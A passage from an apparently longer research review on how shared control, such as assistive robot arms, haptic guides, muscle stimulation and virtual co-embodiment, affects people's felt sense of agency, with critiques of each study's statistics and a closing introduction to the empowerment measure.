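Ratings on all four statements fell as assistance increased. They did not differ significantly between α = 0 and 0.25, or between 0.75 and 1, but every other pair of levels differed, so most of the loss occurred in the middle of the scale. Ueda and colleagues, by contrast, found that felt control was higher at 33% assistance than without help, and did not fall significantly until 95%.

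One reason for the difference may be that the robot task made it easier to compare command and movement. The can stood still and people moved at their own pace, whereas Ueda and colleagues' participants chased an unpredictable target. If people rely on the match between command and movement when they can judge it well, as cue integration suggests, good performance should add less to their sense of control over the arm.

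The joystick may also have led people to plan a different route from the system's. The system always steered in a straight line from the gripper to the can, but a person might push forwards first and twist the joystick later to lower the gripper. With blending, the arm would start to descend while the person was only pushing forwards.

The procedure could have exaggerated the fall. Participants rated their own control just after judging how much the system was helping, so some may have given the rating that seemed logical. They could also usually tell the levels of help apart. When two trials differed by 0.2 or more, more participants were right than wrong about which gave more help. At a difference of 0.1, most said the two were equal.

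### Whether shorter paths cost felt control

Collier and colleagues also measured the length of the gripper's path, treating shorter paths as better performance. Across 120 trials, longer paths correlated with higher agency scores (r = 0.52). They conclude that performance and the sense of agency may trade off against each other.

The correlation is weak evidence for a trade-off because α affects both quantities. The path is nearly straight at α = 1, where the system alone sets the direction, and includes every detour the person makes at α = 0. The published test statistics imply that α also accounts for roughly 41% to 63% of the variation in ranked agency scores, depending on the statement. If α had a correlation of −0.75 with agency scores and −0.7 with path length, those two measures would have a correlation of about 0.52 (−0.75 × −0.7) even if neither influenced the other.

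The 120 points are also not independent, since each person contributed five. Someone who tends to wander and give high ratings adds five points to the upper end of the pattern. The p-value, below one in a billion, is valid only if the 120 observations are independent. This matters less for the basic finding that ratings fell as assistance increased, because every person experienced all five levels.

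A more informative analysis would test whether people felt more in control on longer paths at the same assistance level. It would still be about efficiency rather than success, since a gripper can take a detour and still reach the right place.

The system also had only one possible goal, so it never steered towards the wrong can. If it had, more assistance would have worsened performance by lengthening the path, and presumably lowered felt control as well. The experiment shows that accurate help can reduce felt control, but when the system makes mistakes, performance and felt control could decline together.

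Collier and colleagues note that in some trials with high assistance, the path was nearly as short as possible and the average agency score was above the neutral value of 3. They take this as a sign that a system could perform close to its best while the user keeps a sense of agency.

### The disagreement angle and the dial

A system that is to protect the sense of agency needs some way to estimate it during a movement, when nobody can stop to answer questions. Collier and colleagues propose using their disagreement angle, which they calculate from the user's command and the output:

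disagreement angle = arctan2(|output × user command|, output · user command)

The first term grows as the two arrows point further apart, and the second grows as they line up. If the user commands a movement of 1 unit straight ahead and the arm moves 0.8 units ahead and 0.6 units down, the angle is arctan2(0.6, 0.8), or about 37°. A computer can calculate this angle continuously from signals it already has.

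In the experiment, trials with large average angles mostly had agency scores below neutral. Collier and colleagues plot this relationship but give no statistic for it. The relationship also has the same weakness as the correlation with path length, because for any given aiming error the angle increases with α. People might have responded to something else that changes with α, such as how little the arm reacted when they changed direction. Comparing trials with the same α but different angles would help separate these explanations.

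In the second part of the study, the same 24 people set the assistance level themselves with a dial. They grasped either a thin water bottle or a golf ball on a tee, and the golf ball required more precise alignment. The dial started at 0.5 in every trial, and they could turn it before or during the movement. The experimenters told them that speed did not matter.

| What happened in the 192 trials | Share of trials |
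|---|---|
| Average assistance at or near 0.5 | 53.6% |
| Average assistance around 1 | 20.3% |
| Assistance at 0 | 4.7% |
| No adjustment during the trial | 66.7% |
| An adjustment large enough to notice | 15.6% |

Most of these choices are weak evidence of preference, because 0.5 was also the default. Collier and colleagues acknowledge this, and suspect that many participants found it too demanding to use the dial while steering. But in at least 13% of trials, the dial stayed at a single value other than 0.5 throughout, so the participant must have chosen that value before starting.

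When people moved far from the default, they chose nearly full assistance about four times as often as none, the opposite of what one would expect if feeling in control had been their main concern. They may have cared more about grasping easily, or been curious about what the robot could do. People who depend on such an arm every day may have different priorities.

### A guide that pushes back

A motorised handle, unlike the joystick in the robot-arm study, can push against the user's hand. In *SoftNash*, Inui and Ryu (2025) tested whether such a guide could stay accurate while opposing the user less. Twelve people used a pen-like handle to follow a target moving in three dimensions for 60 seconds. Each person did one trial without help, one with a conventional rigid guide, and six with guides of varying softness. After each trial, they answered ten questions about their sense of agency on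 a scale from 1 to 7.

The softness parameter, τ, sets how much the software avoids departing from the user's command. At each moment, the software chooses the force with the lowest total cost. The cost includes tracking error, the effort of producing the force, and τ times the squared difference between that force and a scaled version of the user's command. For movement along a single line, the solution simplifies to:

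force = (w × tracking force + τ × user's scaled command) ÷ (w + τ)

The tracking force is the force the software would apply if it ignored the user's command, and w is the weight on tracking and effort. Suppose w is 1, the tracking force is 3 newtons to the left, and the user's scaled command is 3 newtons to the right. At τ = 0, the handle pushes 3 newtons to the left. At τ = 1, the two forces cancel out, and at τ = 2, the handle pushes 1 newton to the right, the direction the user commanded.

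Inui and Ryu derive their method from game theory, treating the user and robot as two players who each minimise a cost function. Along a single line, their formula is the same as simple blending with an assistance level of w ÷ (w + τ), although they contrast the two methods. The methods can differ in three dimensions, where the software can yield more in some directions than in others.

| Guide | Tracking error | Conflict energy | Agency (1 to 7) | Workload (0 to 100) |
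|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid | about 9 mm | 0.053 J | 2.05 | 44.0 |
| τ = 0 | about 9 mm | 0.040 J | 2.68 | 43.9 |
| τ = 1 | about 9 mm | 0.020 J | 3.68 | 32.5 |
| τ = 2 | about 9 mm | 0.012 J | 5.39 | 26.8 |
| τ = 3 | about 9 mm | 0.017 J | 5.28 | 35.4 |
| τ = 5 | about 11 mm | at most 0.014 J | 5.66 | 44.7 |
| τ = 8 | about 14 mm | at most 0.014 J | 6.18 | 57.8 |
| None | about 15 mm | 0 J | 6.37 | 65.0 |

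The rigid guide improved tracking but gave people very little sense of agency. With the guide at τ = 2, they tracked just as accurately as with the rigid guide, gave agency scores more than twice as high, and reported the lowest workload. This is better evidence on the supposed trade-off than the path lengths in the robot-arm study, because performance stayed the same while the sense of agency changed greatly. Still, people felt more agency when moving without help than with any guide.

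Conflict energy measures how much the guide opposes the user's movement. Whenever the guide pushes against the hand's movement, the software multiplies the opposing force by the hand's speed and adds up the results over the trial. Conflict energy was 77% lower at τ = 2 than with the rigid guide, with no loss of accuracy, so opposition may matter more to the sense of agency than how much the guide improves the result. People also easily notice a force against the hand, but may feel a force in the direction of movement as part of their own effort.

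The experiment does not isolate the effect of opposition, though, because softer guides also push less overall. Inui and Ryu report conflict energy divided by the total force applied over time, which was about 0.002 for the rigid guide and 0.001 at τ = 2. These rounded figures imply that the rigid guide applied about 0.4 newtons on average and the softer one about 0.2. Conflict energy also does not explain some of the agency scores, which were 3.68 at τ = 1 and 5.28 at τ = 3 although conflict energy was similar (0.020 and 0.017 J). A clearer test would keep the total force constant and vary only how much of it opposes the hand.

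### Two people in one body

The system in the robot-arm study and the guide in the tracking task both worked from the person's actual target. Experiments in virtual reality have tested shared control when the other source of control may have a different goal. In *Virtual Co-Embodiment* (Fribourg, Ogawa and colleagues, 2020), two people wearing headsets shared a first-person view of the same virtual body. The position of its right hand was a weighted average of the positions of their real hands, so one person might have 25% of the control and the other 75%. The robot-arm study adapted its agency questions from this experiment.

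Twelve pairs of men touched virtual spheres with the shared hand. In the free task, each man chose one of four spheres without consulting his partner. In the target task, a coloured halo marked the sphere to touch, and in the trajectory task they also had to follow a set path to it. After each attempt, they rated from 1 to 7 how much they had felt in control. The straight lines that Fribourg and colleagues fitted to the ratings give these values:

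| Share of control | Free task | Target task | Trajectory task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.8 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 4.2 | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| 100% | 6.6 | 6.7 | 6.9 |

Participants' sense of control closely followed their actual control, but it was higher when both people had the same target. Even with 0% control, when participants were only watching their partner's movement, they reported more control in the target task than in the free task. This fits the theory of apparent mental causation, since the hand went where they were thinking of going.

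However, a shared target also made the two hands move alike. The distance between a participant's real hand and the virtual one was smaller with a shared target, and felt control tended to be lower when that distance was larger (a correlation of about −0.84 in each task). The comparator model could therefore also explain the result. Neither account easily explains why felt control at 0% was lower in the trajectory task than in the target task, even though both people knew the goal and the path.

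Puttur Venkatraj, Meijer and colleagues (2024), in *ShareYourReality*, repeated part of this experiment with 20 pairs, most of them friends or couples. Their participants also felt more in control when both people had the same target than when they chose freely (4.53 against 3.45 out of 7). Everyone did the shared-target task first, though, so tiredness or boredom could have contributed to the difference.

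Unlike Fribourg and colleagues, Puttur Venkatraj and colleagues found no effect of the share of control. Average ratings were 4.05 with 25% of the control, 3.97 with 50% and 3.96 with 75%. Based on the trend in the earlier experiment, a move from 25% to 75% should have raised ratings by about two points. Participants in that experiment had full control of the virtual body before each reach, which gave them a new comparison every few seconds. Puttur Venkatraj and colleagues instead asked for one rating after a series of 5 or 17 reaches. A person who uses one assistance level all day might likewise become less aware of how much control they have given up.

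Puttur Venkatraj and colleagues made the controllers vibrate in half of the trials whenever the two real hands overlapped in virtual space. They hoped this would help partners coordinate, but in the free task it lowered participants' sense of control. The vibration may have reminded people that someone else was also moving the hand. In an assisted device, a signal marking each correction could have the same effect, although these participants were not told what the vibration meant.

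### Forces on a reaching hand

Endo and colleagues had 22 people use a motorised handle to move a cursor to one of three targets. In one block of trials the handle pushed their hand towards the correct target. In another it pushed towards a wrong one, which created a conflict of goals, and in a third it did not push. The push began 200 ms after the movement started, lasted 300 ms, and reached 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a litre of water.

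The cursor lagged behind the hand by 300, 500 or 700 ms. After each reach, people estimated the time between the handle reaching the target and the cursor reaching it. Endo and colleagues treat underestimates as intentional binding. At the end of each block, people also rated their agency over the cursor, and the researchers converted these ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

| Force on the hand | Average error in estimating the delay | Rated agency |
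|---|---|---|
| Towards the correct target | −77.6 ms | 0.68 |
| None | −56.0 ms | 0.76 |
| Towards a wrong target | −46.9 ms | 0.56 |

According to the abstract, people experienced stronger agency when the device helped them appropriately. Their ratings were higher only in comparison with a push towards the wrong target, and that difference was not quite significant (p < 0.07). Agency ratings were highest when the handle did not push, whereas in some of the screen tasks help raised them above the unassisted level.

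Binding suggests a different order, with the strongest effect when the handle pushed correctly, but the evidence is weak. Force had no significant overall effect (p = 0.115), and there was only some sign that its effect depended on the delay. Endo and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.41 between delay errors and ratings, so people tended to underestimate the delay more in conditions where they reported more agency. This link is less certain than it looks, because they counted 66 data points, three per person, after standardising each person's scores, which leaves far fewer independent values.

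The correct push also did not help much. People reached the target no faster with it than without it, and they supplied 77% of the force that moved the handle, compared with 80% when it pushed the wrong way. Because the push did not improve performance, people had no improvement to take credit for. The result is therefore better evidence about unwanted force than about useful assistance. People accepted a push in the right direction fairly well and felt less agency when it opposed their aim, although they still reached the correct target in nearly every trial.

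An earlier experiment from the same laboratory suggests that being able to predict the force also matters. In *An embodiment paradigm in evaluation of human-in-the-loop control*, Fröhner, Beckerle and colleagues had eight people move a handle together with a virtual partner. The partner's share of control was either fixed at half or changed at random. People felt more strongly that the virtual hand was part of their body when the share was fixed, but the difference in agency was not significant (p = 0.059). The random changes also made the movement much jerkier, so people may have disliked the jerks rather than the unpredictability.

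### How early help can come

A machine can often react faster than a person, but if it acts first, the person may feel that it has taken over. Kasahara, Nishida and Lopes (2019), in *Preemptive Action*, measured this with electrical muscle stimulation, which contracts a muscle by sending a current through the skin. Twelve people had to tap a touchscreen with their ring finger as soon as a target appeared. In each of 50 trials, a pulse bent the finger at a random moment between 200 ms before the target and 400 ms after it. Vibrating motors on the arm masked the tingling from the current. Participants then rated the tap from 1 ("I did not do it") to 7 ("I did it").

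Without stimulation, participants took 267 ms on average to react. When the pulse almost coincided with the target, they tapped after about 48 ms and rated their sense of agency 1.25 on average. When it came about 300 ms after the target, the average rating was 6.81, but by then most would have tapped anyway. Stimulation 160 ms after the target made people 80 ms faster than usual while preserving part of their sense of agency. The paper's title describes faster reactions "without compromising agency", but the abstract's wording, "without fully compromising" it, is more accurate.

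Kasahara and colleagues explain this by the time it takes to become aware of an intention, which they put at about 200 ms. A movement the device triggers during this period can still seem to come from the person's own decision. The explanation is plausible, but people would give similar ratings if they simply noticed that they had been unusually fast.

The best timing varies greatly between people. *Becoming a Rapid Shooter in a Game Using Embodied Electrical Muscle Stimulation* used a similar tapping task to calculate a "sweet spot" for each of 13 people, and the values ranged from −4.0 to 121.7 ms. The two people at those extremes had normal reaction times only 6 ms apart, so a designer could not work out the right setting from reaction time alone. Nagai, Matsui and colleagues (2024) also point out in *The effect of electrical muscle stimulation on intentional binding* that earlier researchers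 had chosen such timings from explicit ratings without checking them against an implicit measure.

Good timing may have a lasting benefit. Kasahara, Takada and colleagues (2021), in *Preserving Agency During Electrical Muscle Stimulation Training Speeds up Reaction Time*, found that people who trained with stimulation that preserved their agency reacted 8.1 ms faster after taking the device off.

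People find early help harder to accept when they can feel the machine's contribution separately from their own. Davis, Abbott and Stuart (2025), in *Agency-preserving robotic assistance for grasp slip recovery in body-powered prostheses*, simulated a prosthetic hand that the user closes by moving the opposite shoulder to pull a cable, which also carries the grip force back to the shoulder. Twenty people without limb differences held a virtual object that suddenly began to slip, and tried to stop it as quickly as possible. In seven of the eight conditions, the gripper also closed automatically, starting between 0 and 600 ms after the slip began, with enough force to stop the object without the user's help.

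Without help, the median reaction time was 380 ms. The object slipped 25.0 cm less when help came at once, but only 2.5 cm less when it came after 500 ms. At 600 ms, the help no longer made a significant difference, although people still believed it did.

Agency scores generally rose as the help came later. Among the assisted conditions, they were highest at 400 and 500 ms, close to people's own reaction time, so the help reduced agency least at about the time when it was least useful. Help after that point seemed to lower agency again, but this decline was not quite significant (p = 0.061). Every assisted condition scored below the unassisted one.

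Davis and colleagues suggest that people could tell the gripper's movement from their own because they felt it through the cable. Participants noticed the help at every delay, but described help at 400 and 500 ms as "natural" and "synchronous". Better performance did not make up for the loss of agency, which fits the idea that people rely less on results when they can easily compare action and feedback. The questionnaire may also have contributed to the measured loss of agency, because one of its four statements was that the participant was responsible for stopping the object. Someone who had help could reasonably agree less with that, however the grip felt.

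These experiments do not give a single limit for how early help can come. In a finger tap with no decision to make, people kept some sense of agency over a movement about 80 ms faster than their own. When people could feel the device's force, their sense of agency was below the unassisted level at every delay. Both tasks had only one correct response, so the machine could never act against the person's decision.

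*Myo Action* (Tanaka, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) addresses tasks in which the person may decide not to move. Participants had to press a button on a green light but not on a red one. Stimulation at a fixed time presses the button on a red light too, which drastically conflicts with what the person intended. The paper's device instead detects electrical activity in the muscle, which begins before the finger moves, and then stimulates the same muscle. This still saves time because a muscle contracts faster under stimulation than voluntarily.

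The device made people about 23 ms faster than without help. In the task with red and green lights, they kept more of their sense of agency than with stimulation at a fixed time. Waiting for the person's own signal thus avoids acting against their decision, but it saves much less time than the 80 ms Kasahara and colleagues achieved by stimulating people before they started to move.

This approach speeds up a movement without correcting it. The muscle signal shows that the person has started to move, but not whether they are aiming at the right place. Tremor also produces muscle activity, so a device for someone whose hand shakes would have to distinguish tremor from the start of an intended movement, or it could make the tremor worse.

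### Controllers that try to protect the sense of agency

A system could in principle measure disagreement or conflict as it works and adjust its help to keep them low, but if it minimised either measure alone, it would stop helping. At α = 0, the disagreement angle is zero whatever the user does, and a guide that applies no force has no conflict energy.

Inui and Ryu try to avoid this with a score that weights accuracy and lack of conflict equally. The score was highest at τ = 2 (0.891 out of 1). Moving without help scored 0.831, above the rigid guide's 0.761, even though tracking was worst without help. The result depends on the equal weights, which are not based on anything users said about balancing accuracy against conflict.

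*Embodiment-aware control by inference over the operator* (Falcone, 2026) shows the same problem in a simulation. The paper concerns embodiment, the experience of a device as part of one's body, which includes a sense of agency over it. One simulated controller's only objective was to minimise a sign of mismatch between what the operator expected and the device's feedback. It ended up withholding feedback, since an operator who receives none cannot notice a mismatch.

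Falcone's alternative estimates the operator's embodiment from pupil size, eye movements and success at the task. It then chooses settings that favour both success and signs of high embodiment, but is not allowed to use the lowest level of feedback. With simulated operators, embodiment was 1.66 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.76 under the best fixed setting. A simpler controller that used the same estimates did equally well, so the benefit came from estimating the operator's state and having explicit goals.

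No people took part, and Falcone programmed the simulated operators to lose embodiment when feedback was low. The simulation therefore tests the controller's logic, not whether gaze and pupil size indicate how people experience a device. That uncertainty matters because the controller failed when it relied on a signal that carried no information, unless it was briefly calibrated first.

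## What people with motor impairments choose and report

Most of the experiments so far tested students and other people without motor impairments. Help often made their movements faster or more accurate, but they could usually do the task without it. In *Clinical Activities*, from the Assistive Robotics Lab at UCF, eight people with multiple sclerosis tried five everyday tasks with and without a robot arm mounted on a wheelchair. None could do the television remote task without the arm, and seven could with it. A device that lets people do something they couldn't do before adds to their actual control, even if it carries out their commands imperfectly.

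People with impairments may also have fewer ways of giving commands. Participants in the robot-arm study by Collier and colleagues twisted the joystick to raise or lower the gripper. Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2016), in *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*, point out that many people who need such an arm cannot twist a joystick. They must instead switch between four modes, each of which moves the gripper in at most two ways. They might welcome help that a student would find intrusive.

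An experiment often lasts about an hour, but the owner of an assistive arm may use it at every meal. Owners have time to learn what the arm will do, but they also put up with its faults every day. Gopinath and colleagues note that the help they need can also change as a disease progresses or rehabilitation succeeds.

For many wheelchair users, the alternative to a robot's help is a carer. *Adaptive Control in Assistive Application*, by Goldau, Pascher and colleagues, cites research in which people with physical disabilities strongly wished for time alone. Someone whose robot fetches a drink automatically has no more control over the robot arm's path than they had over the carer's arm, but they may gain control over when they drink and who is in the room.

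Studies of people with motor impairments measure several things that are easy to confuse. Preference is which system or setting people would choose, and satisfaction is how pleased they are with the one they used. Both can differ from felt control, since a tired person may choose a robot and be pleased with it even though they feel less in control of it than of the alternatives. Continued use is whether people still use a device months or years later.

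### Choosing how much help to have

Gopinath and colleagues let people adjust how much a robot arm assisted them. Four of the 17 participants had a spinal cord injury, and the rest were uninjured. Participants steered the arm with a joystick in three reaching tasks. Between attempts, they could ask for "more", "less" or "a little more" help, and an operator changed the settings accordingly.

The system used blending, with an assistance level α that depended on its confidence, c, in its prediction of the goal, as Dragan and Srinivasa had proposed. Help began at a lower threshold of confidence and increased steadily until it reached its maximum at an upper threshold. Between the two thresholds, the rule was:

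α = maximum help × (c − lower threshold) ÷ (upper threshold − lower threshold)

Suppose the thresholds are 0.2 and 0.8 and the maximum is 0.6. At a confidence of 0.5, α is 0.3. If the user asks for "more", the operator lowers both thresholds by 0.1 and raises the maximum by 0.1. At the same confidence, α is now 0.7 × 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.47. The arm therefore starts helping earlier and helps more strongly.

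All 17 participants settled on a setting, but some kept more control than was best for their performance, so performing well was evidently not their only aim. They may have wanted to feel in control, disliked the arm's route, or distrusted its predictions of their goal. Only four participants were injured, too few to show much about whether people with impairments choose differently from others.

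Gopinath and colleagues think that because everyone settled, optimal settings may exist. But the procedure made settling likely, because the operator halved the size of the next adjustment whenever someone asked for more help and then immediately for less, or the reverse. People may have stopped asking because further changes were too small to matter. Still, speaking between attempts was probably easier than turning a dial while steering, as people did in Collier and colleagues' study.

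Goldau and colleagues recruited 24 wheelchair users at a rehabilitation trade fair in Düsseldorf. Twenty had limited arm and hand function, three had none, and one had full function. They used a robot arm to take boxes from a shelf and put them in a basket. Software suggested useful directions of movement, which appeared as arrows in smart glasses. Users moved the arm along an arrow with head movements, a joystick or buttons, and could switch to another suggestion. Everyone completed the task.

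Afterwards, participants gave their preferred level of automation on a scale from 0 (fully manual) to 10 (fully automatic). The most common answer was 5, and nobody chose the highest levels. Participants said they wanted to stay independent of technical devices, but agreed that some automation would be helpful or even essential.

These answers are weak evidence about how people would choose between real systems. Participants had tried only one method, which lay between manual and automatic control, and 14 of them had never used an assistive robot arm. The question was also abstract, which makes the middle of the scale an easy answer.

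Participants were often unsure what the arm would do if they followed an arrow, and some came to distrust the suggestions. They wanted the system to show which object it was aiming for, and some also wanted a manual option. People who already used a robot arm with an ordinary joystick had trouble adapting to the new method. Under the comparator model, this uncertainty should weaken the sense of agency even when the suggestions are good. Goldau and colleagues did not measure the sense of agency, so they could not test this.

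In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues, 2020), ten people with mobility impairments ate fruit from a fork held by a robot arm. In the version with the least automation, they chose the angle at which the fork pierced the fruit, when it approached, and the angle at which it reached their mouth. Other versions automated one of these three decisions. Participants had no clear preference for more automation.

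Bhattacharjee and colleagues repeated the comparison online with eight more people, who watched videos of an actor using the robot. There were hints in their answers that people might prefer the least automation, despite the extra effort, when they expected frequent errors of certain kinds, but none of the differences was statistically significant. With such small samples, the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that people were indifferent. Some may have strongly wanted more automation and others less, which would also leave no clear preference overall.

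The robot moved the fork by itself even in the least automated version. So the study, like the flight task, is about which decisions to automate rather than how much to correct a person's steering.

People preferred to control the feeding robot by voice when they ate alone, but their ratings of the web interface rose when they ate and talked with a carer, presumably because speaking commands to a robot interrupts a conversation. People with milder limitations expected better performance from the robot than those with more severe ones, perhaps because they compared it with their own hands rather than with a carer's. If so, results may not generalize even from one group of impaired users to another.

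### Three weeks of manual or automatic control

In *How Autonomy Impacts Performance And Satisfaction* (Kim, Knudsen and colleagues, 2012), ten people with spinal cord injuries used a robot arm for one to two hours a week over three weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to manual or automatic control. The manual group controlled each movement and rotation of the gripper. The automatic group clicked on an object in a camera image, and the arm went to fetch it.

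By the end, the two groups took about the same time to complete the tasks, but the automatic group needed significantly less effort. The manual group had improved a great deal with practice. According to the Assistive Robotics Lab at UCF, where the researchers developed the arm, the groups were about equally fast with objects on a countertop-height shelf, but the automatic group was faster with objects near the floor, which were harder to grasp.

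Kim, Hazlett and colleagues' earlier report on the study, *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction*, gives the satisfaction scores. After three weeks, participants used a questionnaire to rate the arm's effect on their lives from −3 (most negative) to +3 (most positive).

| Part of the questionnaire | Manual group | Automatic group |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | 2.18 | 1.97 |
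| Adaptability | 2.70 | 2.13 |
| Self-esteem | 1.70 | 1.90 |
| Average | 2.19 | 2.00 |

The manual group was more satisfied on average, but only by 0.19 points. If each group had five people, the published standard deviations imply a standard error of about 0.3 for this difference, so it could easily be due to chance. Goldau and colleagues cite the study as having found significantly higher satisfaction with manual control, but the earlier report contains no test of the difference, and the 2012 abstract states only that automation did not raise satisfaction to match the effort it saved.

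That smaller claim is still interesting, because one might expect people with severe impairments to welcome anything that saves effort. In interviews, participants said they could benefit from the arm's automation, but also that they liked being in charge under manual control. Pride in having learned a difficult skill may also have contributed to the manual group's satisfaction. The scale may have hidden a benefit of automation, because both groups scored near the top and each person presumably compared the arm they used with having no robotic arm.

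People who needed more clicks were less satisfied, and this correlation was stronger in the automatic group (−0.90) than in the manual group (−0.30). Kim and colleagues infer that people tolerate a machine's poor performance less than their own. This is plausible, since a person can hope to improve their own steering but can do little about a robot that misses. But the groups were so small that a single participant could change either correlation considerably.

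The questionnaire also had no question about how much people had controlled the arm. Someone could score high on competence because they had picked up a cup unaided for the first time in years, however the arm reached it. The manual group's higher average therefore does not show that feeling in control made people more satisfied.

### When people like help that lowers felt control

Some recent studies did use agency questionnaires, but with people who had no reported impairments. In *Locomotion Variability and User Experience in Smart Wheelchair Human–Robot Interaction* (Kille, Panchea and colleagues, 2026), 18 people, mostly in their twenties, pushed a powered wheelchair from behind rather than sitting in it, so their experience was closer to a carer's than to a wheelchair user's.

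The participants set the chair's forward speed, while the software helped steer it towards the average path each person had taken without help. One kind of help was constant, while the other started strong, faded to nothing halfway, and grew again near the goal, where accuracy mattered most.

| Measure | No help | Constant help | Help that faded midway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sense of agency (1 to 7) | 5.69 | 4.81 | 5.48 |
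| Perceived usefulness (1 to 7) | 4.67 | 5.08 | 5.33 |
| User experience (−3 to 3) | 0.41 | 1.17 | 1.10 |
| Error near the goal | 1.84 cm | 1.67 cm | 1.75 cm |

Constant help lowered the sense of agency significantly, yet people rated the experience better than pushing the chair without help. Some said the chair moved as if it were on rails. Help that faded midway improved the experience about as much, without a significant loss of agency. A rating of the overall experience is therefore a poor measure of whether people feel in control.

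It is less clear why people liked the help, since it did not significantly improve accuracy near the goal. Kille and colleagues suggest that novelty may have raised the ratings. Everyone began without help, so practice could also have made the later trials more pleasant. The fading help was weaker overall, so it is hard to tell whether people felt more agency because of its timing or because there was less of it.

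*Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* (Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues, 2026) tested a system intended for people with severe paralysis on 30 healthy adults. Working in pairs in a simulated kitchen, participants directed two robots to bring each person the right food and drink within ten minutes. They gave commands with an eye tracker and with electrodes that recorded brain activity while they imagined movements. They could cancel a choice by clenching their jaw.

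At the lowest level of automation, participants steered the robots around the kitchen with their eyes. At the middle level, which Douglas and colleagues call shared autonomy, participants chose a destination and the robot drove there. At both levels, they also picked each object and action. Under full automation, they chose only a meal and a drink.

| Level | Pairs that succeeded | Average completion time |
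|---|---|---|
| Steering with the eyes | 2 of 15 (13.3%) | 482.5 s |
| Shared autonomy | 12 of 15 (80.0%) | 424.8 s |
| Full automation | 10 of 15 (66.7%) | 151.1 s |

The difference between 80% and 66.7% is two pairs and was not statistically significant. It may reflect the input devices more than the amount of automation. Under full automation, no pair ran out of time, so the five failures must have been wrong deliveries. In that mode, people chose their food and drink with brain signals alone, which the software classified correctly only 59% of the time in separate tests with two options. With shared autonomy, they selected objects with the more reliable eye tracker. Douglas and colleagues accept that full automation might have done better with the eye tracker.

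Participants generally preferred full automation, which was faster and less tiring. They tended to report more agency with shared autonomy, but the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.065). If the difference is real, people preferred the system that made them feel less in control, much as the wheelchair participants enjoyed the constant help.

Douglas and colleagues argue that people with severe impairments would value the extra agency more, but their experiment could not test this. The wheelchair users at the trade fair avoided the highest levels of automation, which is consistent with the argument. However, they were thinking of a robot they could guide with a joystick, buttons or head movements. Someone who has to imagine a movement for every command, and whose commands the system often misreads, may be more willing to give up control.

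In *Preserving Sense of Agency* (Yang, Patel and colleagues, 2025), 21 people aged 18 to 34 from an American university rated ways of controlling a robot that they had read about but not tried. Yang and colleagues report no impairments among them and recommend further research with disabled people. Respondents watched a 90-second video of a household robot, read about four ways of controlling it, and rated how much agency they would have with each on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers then fitted a statistical model to the ratings.

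| How the robot works | Agency rating predicted by the model |
|---|---|
| The user steers it remotely | 3.4 |
| It acts by itself after the user has taught it | 2.5 |
| It acts by itself as the manufacturer programmed it | 1.5 |
| A hired professional steers it remotely | 1.4 |

Ratings for the two robots that act by themselves differ by a full point, so people's sense of agency may depend on who decided what the robot should do, as well as on who moves it. For respondents who trusted the hired professional, the model predicts a rating of 2.6 for the robot the professional steers, about the same as for the robot the respondents taught.

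Yang and colleagues conclude that a robot programmed by its user preserves the sense of agency well, but its predicted rating of 2.5 is below the middle of the scale. The robot's description also included the option to take over with a controller if the user was dissatisfied. Some of the robot's advantage may come from this option rather than from teaching it the task. An owner with a severe tremor might find it hard to demonstrate the task or use the controller.

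Respondents sometimes preferred a robot that gave them less agency. For watering plants and fetching the mail, they favoured the two robots that acted by themselves, and often ranked last the one they would steer. For fetching medicine or making a snack for a child with allergies, they overwhelmingly wanted to steer. Feeling in control, or being able to prevent mistakes, seemed to matter more when a mistake could do harm.

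Some respondents gave a lower rank to the robot they would steer themselves because they doubted they could control it well. A person whose hand shakes has more reason for that doubt. Input correction could make steering practical for such a person in the tasks where people most want to steer the robot themselves.

### Whether felt control affects continued use

Designers often argue for protecting the sense of agency on the grounds that it helps people accept a system. Kille and colleagues warn that strong assistance may undermine people's sense of control and make them less accepting of a system. Their own results do not show this, since participants rated the experience of constant help as highly as that of fading help. They also write that a stronger sense of agency increases long-term engagement, but cite a general article on the topic by Haggard and Chambon.

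Kim and colleagues observe that few people had adopted assistive robots even though automation had improved performance. There are simpler explanations for this than automation making the robots less satisfying to use. In a discussion before the trial, four of the participants said that simplicity, affordability and reliability mattered most to them in an interface.

These studies do not show that people abandon devices because they feel little agency over them, and on this evidence that link is an assumption. Even Kim and colleagues' participants used the arm only in supervised weekly sessions for three weeks, so they had no chance to leave it unused at home.

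The closest evidence is research cited by Yang and colleagues, in which perceived control had a significant effect on whether people with physical disabilities intended to use care robots. But intention is a poor measure of continued use. Someone may plan to use a robot every day and give up when it keeps breaking down, while someone else may keep using a robot that never feels like their own because the alternative is waiting for a carer.

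To test the link, researchers could lend people an assistive device for a year, measure their sense of agency in the first weeks, and record how often they used it. They would have to separate felt control from success, because people might abandon a device that gives them little control only because it works badly. One way might be to use settings like those of the softer guides that Inui and Ryu tested, some of which gave nearly the same accuracy but very different agency scores. If people were assigned to such settings at random, a difference in use after a year would be much better evidence that felt control matters.

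## What empowerment estimates count when input is corrected

Empowerment is a formal measure of how far people's actions determine what a device does. Records of use can show whether people keep the device, but not how much influence they have over it. Researchers can calculate empowerment without asking anyone how they feel. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, proposed it as a single standard for judging the situation of any animal, robot or person. They noted that a bacterium has more options when there is sugar around it, a chimpanzee when it has high rank, and a person when they have money in the bank.

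Klyubin and colleagues used information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over unreliable channels, to measure how much influence actions have. They treat an action as the message sent and a later state as the message received. The more reliably an observer could work out the action from the later state, the more influence the action had. Counting the available actions would not be enough, because two actions can have the same result and one action can have different results on different occasions.

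### Mutual information and capacity

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. There is one bit of uncertainty about which of two equally likely things will happen, and two bits if there are four. In general, the uncertainty about an outcome S is:

H(S) = −Σ p(s) × log2 p(s)

Here p(s) is the probability of one possible outcome, and Σ means adding up over all of them. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing the action, A, reduces this uncertainty:

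I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

The last term is the uncertainty that remains, on average, for someone who knows the action.

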